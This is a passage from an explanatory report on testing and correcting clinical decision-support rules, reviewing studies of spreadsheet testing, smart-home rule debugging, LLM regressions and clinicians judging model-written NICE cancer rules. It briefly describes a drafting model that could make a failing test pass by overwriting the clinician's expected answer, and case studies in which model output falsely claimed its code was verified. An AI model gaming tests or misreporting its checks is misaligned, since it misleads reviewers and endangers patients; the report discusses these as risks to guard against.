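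Much of the research on testing by non-programmers concerns spreadsheets, whose users write formulas but rarely think of themselves as programmers. Researchers at Oregon State University developed a testing method called "What You See Is What You Test" (WYSIWYT). *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) illustrates it with a spreadsheet that checks whether an order of pens and paper clips fits an office's budget.

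When the user decides that a displayed value is right, they tick its cell. The cell's border then changes from red (untested) towards blue (fully tested), through shades of purple. The colours show coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised. This method measures coverage by counting the links between formulas. The formula that checks the budget has two branches, and a tick covers only the links in the branch that produced the value. The border therefore turns purple, and the user has to find an order that leads to the other result.

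*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) summarises the group's experiments, in which nearly all the participants were business students. In two controlled experiments, students who used the method covered more of the spreadsheet with fewer redundant tests and made more correct changes when asked to modify it. They also judged more realistically whether their spreadsheets still contained errors. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, and the researchers were evaluating their own method. But the students benefited without learning any testing theory, which is encouraging for reviewers with little time for training.

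High coverage doesn't make a rule correct. If a clinical tool coloured each condition of the CT rule in this way, the ten patients in the main table would turn every condition blue, even in the faulty version. Low coverage is more informative because it shows which parts nobody has checked. The patient vignettes in Gupta and colleagues' study, for example, covered only 64% of the rules.

Finding inputs that reach an untested part is often difficult, so the Oregon State team added a "Help Me Test" button that searches for suitable inputs and leaves the user to judge the result. Fisher and colleagues compared random inputs with a search aimed at a particular untested link, and the search was usually much more effective. Oregon State's list of studies, *End-User Software Engineering*, describes a trial in which 12 people thought aloud while modifying a spreadsheet. The six who had the button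 did much better. They tried their own values first, turned to the button when they got stuck, and then used it often.

The same division of work would suit clinical rules. A clinician could start with the patients who come to mind, and software could add combinations that nobody had considered. Some of these would be medically impossible, but a clinician could quickly cross them out.

### Approving a wrong answer

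All these tests depend on a person's judgement of what is correct, which can be wrong. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko et al., 2011) reviews studies in which spreadsheet users misjudged between 5% and 23% of values and were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. At those rates, a reviewer who judged 15 test patients would make roughly one to three mistakes, mostly by approving wrong results.

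Users of "What You See Is What You Test" judge a value that is already on the screen. Writing the expected answer first should make it harder to approve a wrong result by default, but these studies didn't compare the two orders. A clinician can write a wrong expected answer, for instance by misremembering the age limit. If the rule has the right limit, the test will fail and somebody will look into it, so the mistake goes unnoticed only if the rule has the same wrong limit.

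Some tools display values while model-written code runs. For the CT rule, such a display could put "true" or "false" next to each condition for the chosen patient. Seeing values can help reveal a mistake, as when the blank results in Liu and colleagues' astronaut spreadsheet showed that the code wasn't counting every mission. But Ko and colleagues report that spreadsheet users who saw values immediately, with no feedback on whether they were correct, became significantly more overconfident. Showing the values next to an expected answer would therefore be safer than showing them alone.

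A reviewer can also write a statement that should hold for every patient. Cook and colleagues let spreadsheet users set limits on a cell, for example that a student's extra credit must be between 1 and 50, and the program circled any value outside them. In one experiment, students with such limits found more errors, and found them faster, than students without them. The researchers had supplied those limits, but students in a follow-up study chose to write their own and did so quite accurately.

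For the CT rule, a clinician might write "nobody under 60 gets this suggestion". That sentence gives the expected answer for 256 of the 512 combinations. A program could try all 256 and would find that the version without brackets violates the statement in 252 of them. "Nobody without weight loss gets this suggestion" would expose the other 126 false alerts, which are for patients aged 60 or over. A clinician can write both sentences directly from the guideline without choosing any test patients. But these statements can't reveal missed alerts, because a rule that never fired would satisfy both. The reviewer still needs test patients who should get a suggestion.

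### Which tests come to mind

Non-programmers may test only the ordinary cases when left to themselves. For *Toward a Better Understanding of End-User Debugging Strategies*, Manfredi, Andrao and colleagues (2022) interviewed five primary school maths teachers who had never programmed. They showed the teachers trigger-action rules for an educational device on which children place number tiles in order, and asked how the teachers would check the rules and which three actions they would try.

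All five imagined trying the device with pupils in class. Three would have placed one tile at a time and checked the response after each, while another would have placed all the tiles and checked only the final result. Two proposed trying a tile with a symbol instead of a number. A third considered this but decided it wasn't essential, because the game was about ordering numbers.

A clinician might similarly begin with a typical pancreatic cancer patient, such as a 70-year-old with weight loss and back pain. The rule without brackets handles that patient correctly. Testing the rule on a 25-year-old with a sore back would reveal the error, but the clinician may never think of such a patient because there is no obvious connection with pancreatic cancer.

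The teachers then read another set of rules with two kinds of planted error: rules that gave conflicting actions for the same trigger, and different rules that produced the same outcome. Two teachers checked each rule separately and found no errors. The three who also considered how the rules worked together all found the conflict, and one of them also found the redundancy. The study had only five participants, who never ran the rules, so it can't show how common each approach is, but it does illustrate a problem that clinical reviewers will face. A reviewer who tests only the CT rule won't see that a 62-year-old with weight loss and upper abdominal pain would get three alerts, because that requires running the patient through all the active rules at once.

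### Writing the tests before the alert

Some hospitals have used written tests for clinical alerts. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes an alert for emergency nurses at a medical centre in Dallas. A stroke can make swallowing unsafe, so a patient who takes a tablet may inhale it. The nurses wanted a warning before giving oral medicine to a patient with a suspected stroke who had not yet had a swallowing check.

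The team wrote acceptance tests, which set out what the alert must do before the hospital will accept it. An analyst discussed the details with emergency nurses and doctors at least weekly, and the team put the requirements into spreadsheet tables that clinicians could review. The tables covered five things:

- where the alert applied and to which staff
- what triggered it (scanning the medicine's barcode)
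- the logic that decided whether it appeared
- the choices it offered the nurse
- what the system did after the nurse responded

A program then compared the tables with the alert's settings in the record system. Every check failed at first, as it should have, because the alert did not exist yet. More checks passed as the alert was built, and the remaining failures showed what was missing or wrong. One table required the alert to stay silent for 24 hours after a nurse recorded that the patient could take oral medicines. The analyst had set this period to two hours, so nurses would have seen the same warning repeatedly. The team corrected the setting before the alert went live.

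These checks compare the alert's settings with its specification without running the alert on patients, so they can find build errors but not mistakes in the specification. The original rule looked for scheduled oral medicines, and so did its test. Emergency doctors often order medicines "as needed" instead, and the alert didn't fire for those patients. The test matched the rule, so it passed, and the team discovered the gap only when it ran the alert silently on real patients. An invented patient with an as-needed order would also have exposed the gap, but someone would have had to think of that case.

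The tests took little time to prepare and run. An analyst needed 15 to 60 minutes to fill in a test table and another 10 to 15 minutes to import it. The alert's full set of more than 130 checks ran in under a second. The centre added them to a collection of tests for its live system. That collection had grown to 6,126 checks and ran in less than three minutes.

Rerunning old tests can reveal faults introduced later. At the Brigham, a two-year-old test patient who was due a lead test would have stopped getting the reminder as soon as someone added the smoking condition. But stored test patients can go out of date. A test using a patient with the old amiodarone code would have kept passing after the drug's code changed, even though the rule missed every new patient on the drug.

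Basit and colleagues showed that a hospital can work this way with a commercial record system, but they didn't measure whether its alerts became more reliable. Users reported no faults after the launch. That is reassuring about false alerts but is weak evidence about missed ones, which users seldom notice.

### Testing thousands of paths

Ten or 15 patients are enough for a rule the size of the CT rule, but some clinical logic is far larger. Lobach, Johns and colleagues built a system that recommends treatment for five symptoms of lung cancer: pain, fatigue, breathlessness, anxiety and depression (*Increasing Complexity in Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support*, 2016). Expert panels had written the algorithms as flowcharts. The simplest, for fatigue, had 29 decision points and 19 separate paths to a recommendation, while the one for pain had 1,425 decision points and 3,194 paths.

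The team began with hundreds of generated patients whose correct recommendations it had set in advance. It then wrote a program to cover every path. The program follows one branch at each decision until it reaches a recommendation, and keeps a list of the branches it hasn't taken. It then returns to the most recent branch on the list, follows it to the end, and repeats this until the list is empty. The test data included values at the limits of each decision, such as the pain score at which "moderate" becomes "severe".

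One path, for example, covers a patient with a pain score of 8 out of 10 who has normal kidney function and takes only slow-release opioids. The expected recommendation is to add a fast-acting opioid. A wrong recommendation could harm a patient, so the team required every result to match the algorithm before releasing the rules.

Testing the five algorithms took about 240 hours over nine months. The pain algorithm went through five rounds in six months. The team spent another 40 hours testing the whole system, from data entry to printed report, with ten example patients it had constructed by hand. Most faults at that stage came from the data the clinic sent, such as dates in a format the rules couldn't read.

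The tests found programming errors, including irregularities in opioid dose conversion, and flaws in the experts' flowcharts. The system could advise increasing a patient's medicine for depression while also advising no change to the same medicine for anxiety. Each recommendation may have been reasonable by itself. Clinical experts had to decide what the system should recommend, but the original panels had stopped meeting and the programmers could consult only two specialists. A hospital testing a large set of rules should therefore keep its specialists available until testing ends.

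The system also handled missing data differently from the CT rule. Each rule first checked that it had all the facts it needed. If any were missing, it reported that it couldn't run instead of treating the blank as "no". This makes it easy to write the expected answer for an incomplete record, although a rule that stops too often won't help many patients.

After the program generated its results, research staff searched them for wrong recommendations, and a clinical expert reviewed the advice. The approved results then became the expected answers for later versions. This saved clinicians from writing thousands of expected answers in advance, but if the reviewers approved a wrong recommendation, later tests would treat the mistake as correct and flag any correction as an error.

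### Who supplies the expected answers

If a language model writes both a rule and the test patients and expected answers for it, the tests will usually pass, but they will share any misunderstanding in the rule. Suppose the model takes "new-onset diabetes" to mean diabetes of any duration. It writes a rule with no time limit, then invents a 70-year-old with weight loss and a 20-year history of diabetes and records "suggest a scan" as the expected answer. The rule suggests a scan, so the test passes. A reviewer who sees a passing test labelled "new-onset diabetes" has less reason to look for the error than if there had been no test.

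People can make the same mistake, as the swallowing alert in Dallas showed. The expected answer needs to come from a separate reading of the source, whoever writes it. Taking it from the rule's own output is a worse mistake, because the test then compares the rule with itself. Such a test can show that a later version behaves differently, but not that the original was right.

A second model that sees only the guideline is more independent than the model that wrote the rule. But separately written programs can share mistakes, as Ron and colleagues found, so a clinician still has to check the second model's answers.

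A better use of the model is to have it propose patients and leave the answers blank. It could suggest patients on each side of every limit, patients with each feature alone, patients with missing or old entries, and patients who resemble the intended ones but shouldn't get an alert. The reviewer then fills in the answers from the guideline before seeing the rule's results. This takes little time for 15 patients, and a clinician can do it at least as well as a programmer.

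When the guideline doesn't specify a detail, such as the amount of weight loss, the team should settle it with a specialist and record the decision.

The finished answers should also be stored where the drafting model can't change them. Otherwise, when a test fails, the model could make it pass by replacing the clinician's answer with the rule's instead of correcting the rule.

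## Finding the cause of a wrong result and correcting it

A failed test shows that a rule is wrong for one patient. Someone then has to find the part of the rule that caused the wrong result and change it without breaking anything else. Non-programmers struggle with both, and they often find the faulty part but can't fix it.

In *Debugging Support for End-User Mashup Programming*, Kuttal, Sarma and Rothermel (2013) measured finding errors and correcting them separately, using Yahoo Pipes, a visual tool for combining information from websites. Their 16 participants studied subjects such as statistics and entomology, and had some experience with web languages but little or no training in computer science. Each participant received two programs, each with three deliberately inserted errors, and a description of the correct output. Half used the ordinary tool, and half used a version that listed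 the faulty parts, explained each fault in plain words and gave hints for fixing it.

| Seeded errors | Located with the ordinary tool | Fixed with the ordinary tool | Fixed with the list and hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produce an error message (24 chances) | 17 | 9 | 20 |
| Produce no message (24 chances) | 11 | 3 | 20 |
| Total (48 chances) | 28 | 12 | 40 |

Seven of the eight students using the ordinary tool located a broken web address, but only one found the right address to replace it. Students did worse on errors inside a smaller program nested in the main one, locating three of 16 and fixing one.

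Most faults in clinical rules produce no error message, so the second row is more relevant. The improvement with the list is impressive, but the researchers had deliberately introduced errors of kinds their software could detect.

### Thirty people in a simulated smart home

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, watched people look for the causes of faults in smart-home rules and try to correct them. Thirty participants spent a total of 84 hours in a simulated house, where each worked on five faults, such as a blind that opened when it was dark outside. For each fault, the researchers described the goal and the problem but not the cause. Participants then went through some daily routines in the simulator, saw the fault happen and tried to fix the rules.

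Ten people edited the rules by hand. On four of the five tasks, at most two people produced a completely correct repair. Five succeeded on the easiest task, which only required changing a time of day.

The researchers identified 16 kinds of obstacle. In 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, people misunderstood how the parts of a single rule worked, and all 21 sessions ended without a correct repair. Some added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting it to run at 10 pm as well as at its usual time, but the addition stopped it from running at almost any time other than 10 pm. Others left the faulty rule alone and wrote a second rule to cancel it, such as one that closed the blind at 10 pm, but the first rule could still open the blind later that night.

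People also failed because they didn't know what the house could measure. Four of the ten never realised that it had an outdoor brightness sensor, which they needed for one repair. Similarly, a clinician might not know, for example, that a patient record stores weights as numbers that a rule could compare.

The other 20 participants used software that proposed repairs. Ten marked on a timeline when a device had acted wrongly or failed to act, and the software searched for rule changes that would have prevented those mistakes. For the other ten, the software inferred the mistakes from what people did by hand, such as closing a blind that had just opened. Participants then chose among the proposed repairs.

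People who marked the mistakes did significantly better than the unaided group on three of the five tasks, though they took about 11 minutes per task instead of five. Inferring the mistakes helped significantly on only one task. It worked badly when nobody was there to react. In one task, a gate stayed open while the occupants slept, and none of the ten sessions produced a correct proposal. Clinical software that learned only from dismissed alerts would likewise be unable to correct for alerts it failed to raise.

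With the software's help, more than half of the people who misunderstood a rule's logic still ended up with a correct repair. But they were now reviewing changes they hadn't written, and this caused new mistakes. Zhang and colleagues saw clear misreading, such as "above" for "below", in one unaided session, compared with 28 of 50 sessions where people marked the mistakes and 18 of 50 where the software inferred them. In 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, participants rejected every correct repair the software offered. The software could also show what each repair would have done in the past, but participants looked at that display in only nine sessions. A clinical tool should therefore show the effects of a change by default, since reviewers may not open a separate screen to see them.

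### Asking why a rule did not fire

Software can help people find the cause of a wrong result by answering questions about that result. Suppose a 67-year-old patient has "abnormal weight loss" on record, and the GP adds nausea. The reviewer expects the CT rule to suggest a scan, but no suggestion appears.

To explain why a rule did not fire, a program first checks whether the rule ran. If it did, the program works back from the result through the conditions. When conditions are joined by AND, it reports the false ones, since any one of them is enough to stop the rule from firing. When they are joined by OR, it reports the whole group, because the group is false only if every condition in it is false. For each false condition, it shows which codes the rule looked for and what the record contains.

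| Check | Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the rule run? | Yes | The GP added nausea today |
| Is the patient 60 or over? | True | Aged 67 |
| Does the record have weight loss? | **False** | The rule looked for "weight loss" and "unintentional weight loss"; the record has "abnormal weight loss" |
| Does the record have at least one other feature? | True | Nausea |

The reviewer can now see that the value set lacks a code. Other missed alerts would produce different answers. If a drafter had left constipation out of the rule, the answer for a patient with constipation would be that none of six features was present, and the reviewer could notice that the list should have seven. For a patient who turned 60 after the last coded symptom, the answer would be that the rule hadn't run.

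The same method can explain a false alert. If the CT rule lacked its brackets, the answer for a 25-year-old with a sore back would be that back pain alone was sufficient, which would show that the conditions were grouped incorrectly.

This kind of explanation shows which condition blocked the rule, but not what should change. For example, if the weight loss appeared only in the GP's typed notes, the condition would still be false, but adding a code to the value set wouldn't help. The reviewer's expected answer could also be wrong.

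*Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) introduced a way to find faults by asking questions, in a tool for making animated 3D worlds. The user presses a "why" button and chooses a question from a menu, such as why a character didn't shrink. The tool then displays the events and conditions that prevented it. In the researchers' earlier observations, 68% of programmers' questions were about something that hadn't happened, and half of all errors came from false assumptions made while trying to fix an earlier error. An early, accurate answer could therefore prevent further errors.

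In six matched situations, people found and fixed faults almost eight times as fast with the Whyline debugging tool. They also completed an average of 3.2 of six programming tasks, compared with 2.25 without it. But only five people used the tool and four worked without it. The participants were master's students in human-computer interaction, and some were experienced programmers, so these results are weak evidence of how doctors or nurses would perform.

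In *Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications* (2019), Manca, Paternò and colleagues tested a similar idea on 20 people who were not professional developers. Their tool lets the user set up a situation, such as an 81-year-old with a given breathing rate, and shows which rules would run. A "why not" button highlights the parts of a rule that the situation doesn't satisfy. The tool also warns about conflicting rules.

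| Task | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widen a rule that was too restrictive | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Correct a confusion between an event and a lasting state | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct two rules that conflicted | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because participants tried each task without the tool first. They also only described their corrections when working without it, but edited the rules when working with it. Even with the tool, 12 people failed the second task, so seeing which part of a rule is unmet doesn't always help people understand it. Some complained that the tool didn't make clear that the fault could be in the rule rather than in the situation they had entered.

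Faults that involve several rules are harder to explain. In *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019) tested a tool called EUDebug on 15 students with no programming experience. The students entered 12 rules that the researchers had written to cause five problems: two contradictions, two duplications and an endless loop. EUDebug warned them about each problem and offered a step-by-step simulation.

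Students explained the problem correctly 77.8% of the time after seeing only the warning, and 83.8% of the time after using the simulation. They chose when to use the simulation, so the small difference may not be due to it. Students found the loop hardest to explain, and were correct 50% of the time after seeing only the warning and 71% of the time after using the simulation.

In one set of contradictory rules, leaving work locked the office door, locking the door armed a camera, and arming the camera unlocked the door. All 15 students rejected the last rule, but four gave reasons that ignored the chain, such as wanting the door to stay locked. This didn't matter in the study because nobody had to repair the rule, but a clinician who rejects a faulty rule for the wrong reason may ask for the wrong correction.

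### Correcting a rule by conversation

With a language model, the reviewer can describe the fault in ordinary words and have the model rewrite the rule. Case studies show that people who can't program can produce working software this way. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a woman with no software background specified, tested and corrected an app through conversations in Romanian. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a larger app that a non-developer and a developer repaired together, with the non-developer doing about 80% of the work. At every step, the model's output included a claim that it had verified its code, but testing kept revealing errors.

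Both reports are by people who judged their own app a success, and neither report measured how many faults remained. In the survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), however, non-developers, novices and professionals all reported that they often had to repeat or rephrase requests, and that code could look correct but behave wrongly.

A clearer explanation from the model may not be enough to help people correct a fault. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote the error messages of the programming language Python. Participants liked the new messages but didn't reliably fix more faults or fix them faster.

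Conversation with an AI makes it easy to keep changing a rule until the visible error disappears. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *My IoT Puzzle*, note that non-programmers already tended to work this way with spreadsheets and web tools. In a clinical rule, a change that corrects the result for one patient can leave most of the fault in place.

Without its brackets, the CT rule suggests a scan for a 25-year-old who has only back pain. The reviewer writes, "This patient shouldn't get a suggestion." The table shows four changes a model might make and their effects across the 512 combinations of conditions.

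| Change to the rule | Is the 25-year-old's result now correct? | Combinations whose result changes | False alerts left | Missed alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the age limit to back pain | Yes | 4 | 374 | 0 |
| Apply the age limit to every feature | Yes | 252 | 126 | 0 |
| Delete back pain | Yes | 7 | 372 | 1 |
| Put in the missing brackets | Yes | 378 | 0 | 0 |

All four changes satisfy the request, but only the last one corrects the rule. Deleting back pain also makes the rule miss patients aged 60 or over who have weight loss and back pain but no other feature. A better request would include the reason: "Every patient must be 60 or over and have weight loss, whichever other feature they have."

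The reviewer's complaint can also be mistaken. Some of the marketing and sales staff in Virk and Liu's study criticised parts of an analysis that were correct. If the model changes a correct rule in response to such a complaint, it will introduce an error, so the reviewer should check the expected answer against the guideline before asking for a change.

### When a correction breaks something that worked

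Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems build four small web apps and then change them through scripted requests. One app scheduled speakers and allowed each speaker only one slot. After a later request to allow several speakers in a slot, all three systems lost the original limit. The CT rule could similarly lose its weight-loss condition if a reviewer asked to add another symptom.

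In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote programs for 542 short tasks and then made seven successive changes to each program. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the changes broke some behaviour that had previously been correct. These were older models, and newer ones may break less. In *TensorBench* (2026), 16.1% of Claude 4.7's changes broke at least one existing test, down from 27.1% for Claude 4.6.

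Models still break working software when they change it, though. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on long series of requests, and for nine of them the most common new kind of failure was breaking something that already worked. Most of the broken tests came from earlier requests in the same series, so the model had broken its own work, but it no longer had the earlier conversation and had never been given the tests. A clinical rule is much smaller than the software in these studies, so correcting a single rule is probably less risky. A hospital's full collection of rules is more comparable to that software, especially when many rules share the same value sets.

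To guard against changes that break earlier behaviour, Ma and colleagues tested a "verification gate" that reran the earlier tests after each change. If a test failed, the system restored the last version that had passed and let the model try once more. This was the only strategy they tested that helped every model, raising the final score from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for a much smaller model. The gate and the final score appear to rely on the same tests, so the study doesn't show how well the gate protects behaviour that no test covers.

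Telling a model to be careful is a poor substitute for telling it which tests to check. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) found that general instructions to work test-first raised the regression rate of small models from 6.08% to 9.94%. Giving the models a map of which tests each change could affect reduced the rate to 1.82%.

### A safer way to change a rule

These results suggest the following procedure for a clinical rule, although nobody in these studies tried it with clinicians:

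1. **Save the failing patient as a test.** The reviewer writes the expected answer and its source in the guideline before anyone changes the rule.
2. **Find the cause.** The reviewer uses a "why" or "why not" answer to decide whether to change the rule, a value set, the way staff record data or the expected answer.
3. **Request one correction.** The request states the general requirement as well as the failing patient, and the model works from the current approved version.
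4. **Compare the two versions.** Software lists the kinds of patient whose result has changed, along with any change to the trigger, the codes or the wording of the alert.
5. **Rerun every earlier test.** If one fails, the team restores the old version and tries again. If the correction changed a shared value set, the team also runs the tests for every other rule that uses it.
6. **Approve the new version.** The earlier approval applied to different logic, so a reviewer has to approve the corrected rule before it goes live.

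For step 4, software can run both versions of the CT rule on all 512 combinations and group the differences into a list. If the model had deleted the back pain condition, the list would have seven entries. One would show that patients aged 60 or over with weight loss and back pain no longer get a suggestion, which a clinician would recognise as wrong. For conditions with many possible values, such as age, a solver can search for a patient for whom the versions give different results.

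A list of differences can't reveal errors that both versions share. If the model applied the age limit to every feature, the list would correctly show that patients under 60 no longer get a suggestion, but it wouldn't show the 126 remaining false alerts. The improved set of ten test patients from the previous section, in which patient 2 has back pain, wouldn't reveal them either. That set would detect the deletion of back pain but neither of the changes to the age limit. The statement "nobody without weight loss gets this suggestion" would expose all three bad corrections, so step 5 should include the reviewer's general statements as well as individual patients.

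Vir and colleagues provide some evidence that software can check such statements. Their tool turns a user's requirements for a web app into fixed checks on its code. It found all 30 errors that the researchers had planted, while the best language model found 26. But each planted error broke a requirement that someone had already stated. The tool could fully express and check only 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally in their earlier tests.

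### How far the smart-home findings apply to clinicians

Clinicians have some advantages over the people in the smart-home studies. They know which patients need a scan, can consult a written guideline, and can usually ask an analyst for help. This should make them better at recognising a wrong result and at using example patients to choose between two versions of a rule.

Medical knowledge is less likely to help someone understand how rules work. An expert on pancreatic cancer can still assume that a rule checks the record continuously, or that a second rule will cancel the first. If a rule says "above" where it should say "below", a doctor might notice because the result makes no medical sense, or might misread it as the word they expected. None of these studies tested this.

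Clinical rules are also harder to repair than most of the rules in these experiments. The smart-home rules usually had one or two conditions, and participants could watch a light or a blind respond. The CT rule has nine conditions and runs alongside many other rules, and when it misses an alert, the clinician sees nothing happen. A bad repair can also delay a cancer diagnosis. The low success rates of unaided participants are therefore a good reason not to leave clinicians to edit rules alone. An analyst, or software that can trace a result, should find the technical cause, and the clinician should decide what each affected patient should get.

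## Studies of clinicians judging model-written logic

Few researchers have tested how well clinicians judge rules that a language model wrote. In the most relevant study, which includes the CT rule, Gupta and colleagues asked three clinicians to check the rules that Claude Opus 4.5 had drafted from NICE's guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer.

### Three clinicians and NICE's cancer rules

The staged method, in which the model lists terms, then relations, then rules, produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. One-step generation produced 42 for pancreatic cancer and 59 for lung cancer. The clinicians worked independently after an introduction to the programming language. For each rule, they saw NICE's wording, the code and a version in controlled natural language.

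For the CT rule, the controlled version listed the age limit and weight loss, then required "at least 1 and at most 7 of" the other features. This wording makes the grouping clear, so a clinician would have had a good chance of spotting missing brackets. But the text was only partly English, because it still contained fragments of code such as `have("weight loss")`.

The clinicians gave each translation one of five verdicts. The examples in the last column apply them to the CT rule.

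| Verdict | Definition | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No translation | The recommendation produced no rule | There is no CT rule |
| Correct | The translation is completely correct | The rule matches NICE's wording |
| Incorrect | The translation is medically or logically wrong | Back pain alone is enough for a scan |
| Missing key information | The translation is incomplete "but still clinically effective" | "Urgent" is missing |
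| Hallucinated content | The rule contains something that isn't in the guideline | "Pancreatic protocol CT" replaces "CT" |

The clinicians judged an average of 54.8% of the staged translations of the lung guideline correct, compared with 58.2% of the one-step translations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Results were better for the pancreatic guideline. Nearly half of the staged lung translations were incomplete, wrong or missing, though Gupta and colleagues describe the overall match with the guidelines as strong.

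Most errors were omissions. The model dropped words such as "urgent", and it wrote a rule that called for surveillance without naming pancreatic cancer as the disease to look for. It also kept some long phrases whole, such as "enhancing solid component in the cyst", instead of separating the cyst from the finding. Such phrases are faithful to the guideline, but a computer can match them only if the patient's data contain the same phrases.

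The pancreatic results may also make the method look better than it is. The model's instructions included six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guidance. These gave the model finished translations of some of the rules that the clinicians judged, including the CT rule. The lung rules are a better guide to how the method would perform on a new guideline.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

The three clinicians agreed fairly well with one another. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

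kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the staged rules, Cohen's kappa was 0.716 on both cancers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This statistic compares two raters, so the single figure for three clinicians is presumably an average. If, for example, chance alone would make two clinicians agree on 40% of the rules, a kappa of 0.716 would mean that they agreed on about 83% and gave different verdicts on about seven of the 40 pancreatic rules.

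Reviewers can also agree because they have all missed the same error. The version of NICE's recommendation on the sample review sheet left out the ultrasound option, and so did the model's rule. If all three clinicians marked that rule correct, they would agree perfectly on a rule that omits part of the guideline.

The verdict "missing key information" causes a different problem because the clinician has to judge both that something important is missing and that the rule would still work in practice. Suppose the CT rule lacks "urgent". One clinician might assume that a GP would order the scan quickly anyway and choose this verdict. Another might worry about the delay and call the rule incorrect. Their verdicts would disagree even though they had found the same fault. The definition also makes omissions sound fairly harmless, although the study didn't test their effect on patients.

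The study's most important gap is that it can't show how many faults the clinicians missed. If all three overlooked an error, the rule counted as correct. To measure this, the researchers would have had to deliberately add errors to the rules (seeded errors). They could have changed "60 and over" to "over 60" in one rule, removed an exception from another, and counted how many of these errors each clinician found. A reliable estimate would need quite a few seeded errors, because if a clinician found eight out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

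The study's materials contain errors that would have made a good test. In the worked example of the CT rule, the researchers wrote the age condition as `X>60`, which excludes patients aged exactly 60. They also required "unexplained" weight loss, a word that isn't in NICE's recommendation. Claude's rule had the correct age limit and plain "weight loss", so it was more faithful to the recommendation than the example it was supposed to imitate. The researchers knew both the guideline and the programming language but still published the faulty example, which suggests that such mistakes are easy to overlook.

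Gupta and colleagues published some of the material needed for a better test, namely each clinician's verdicts and rules that people had written from the same guidelines. Someone could run the human-written and model-written rules on the same patients, find the cases where the results differ, and check whether the clinicians had approved the rules that caused the differences. This test would miss any error that appears in both versions.

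### Twenty patients and a rule that never fired

The researchers separately tested the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions that oncologists had based on real cases. The model extracted the facts from each description, and an ordinary program applied the rules to those facts. The researchers then compared the results with recommendations that clinicians had validated.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
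| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Share of the system's recommendations that were right | 0.894 |
| Recall | Share of the expected recommendations that appeared | 0.766 |
| F1 | A combined score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.825 |

Across the 20 patients, the system gave 59 of the 77 expected recommendations, missed 18 and gave seven that it shouldn't have. Missed recommendations were more than twice as common as unwanted ones.

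These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how good the rules were or how well the clinicians judged them. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing or extra patient facts, not to the rules. The test patients also activated only about 64% of the rules, so the test could not reveal faults in the rest.

Rule 1.1.5 should have applied to seven patients, but it didn't fire for any of them. The rule may have been faulty, or its wording may not have matched the extracted facts. One of the worked examples shows how a mismatch could arise. Its list of terms contains "unclear diagnosis", but its rule checks for "diagnosis unclear". A clinician would read these as the same, but the program would treat them as different facts. The model had instructions to use the rules' own terms when it extracted facts, which should prevent most such mismatches. Still, a reviewer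 who only compared the rule with the guideline could not find one.

### Guideline authors reviewing human-written rules

Rules written by people can also need a lot of correction, even when experts help to write them. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* (Trafton, Martins and colleagues, 2010) describes ATHENA-OT, a system that advised American primary care doctors on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Specialists in health data met pain experts about 30 times over nine months to turn a 2003 guideline for military and veterans' healthcare into rules. They had to decide, for example, which drugs the guideline meant by "long-acting agents".

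The team also wrote a "Rules Document" that explained the rules in simple but precise English. Three of the guideline's authors reviewed it. For each rule, they said whether it matched the guideline's intended meaning and whether anything needed clarification. After the first round, the team redesigned the system and sent them a revised document.

| Type of rule | Agreement, round 1 | Agreement, round 2 | Clarification needed, round 1 | Clarification needed, round 2 |
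| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting an opioid | 93% | 43% | 7% | 64% |
| Adjusting the dose | 89% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Switching drugs | 100% | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| Stopping an opioid | 28% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Medical warnings | 80% | 69% | 75% | 0% |
| Psychiatric warnings | 94% | 89% | 30% | 15% |
| Psychosocial warnings | 63% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| Which patients the system covers | 66% | 100% | 44% | 0% |

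Some first-round problems came from following the guideline too literally. It covered non-cancer pain, so the team excluded every patient with a cancer diagnosis. The authors objected that someone with cancer can also have chronic pain from another cause. They also objected to firm advice to stop opioids based on a recorded psychiatric or substance abuse diagnosis, because a doctor would need to assess the patient's current condition. The redesigned system showed all the treatment options, with reasons for and against each, instead of recommending one.

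The sharp fall in agreement on starting an opioid came mostly from a safety concern that nobody had raised in the first round. Some short-acting opioids come combined with paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory drug, so a patient who already takes either of those drugs, perhaps bought without a prescription, could overdose. One author noticed that the advice didn't tell doctors to check for this, and the omission affected many of the rules. The guideline itself said only that doctors should assess a patient's current medications.

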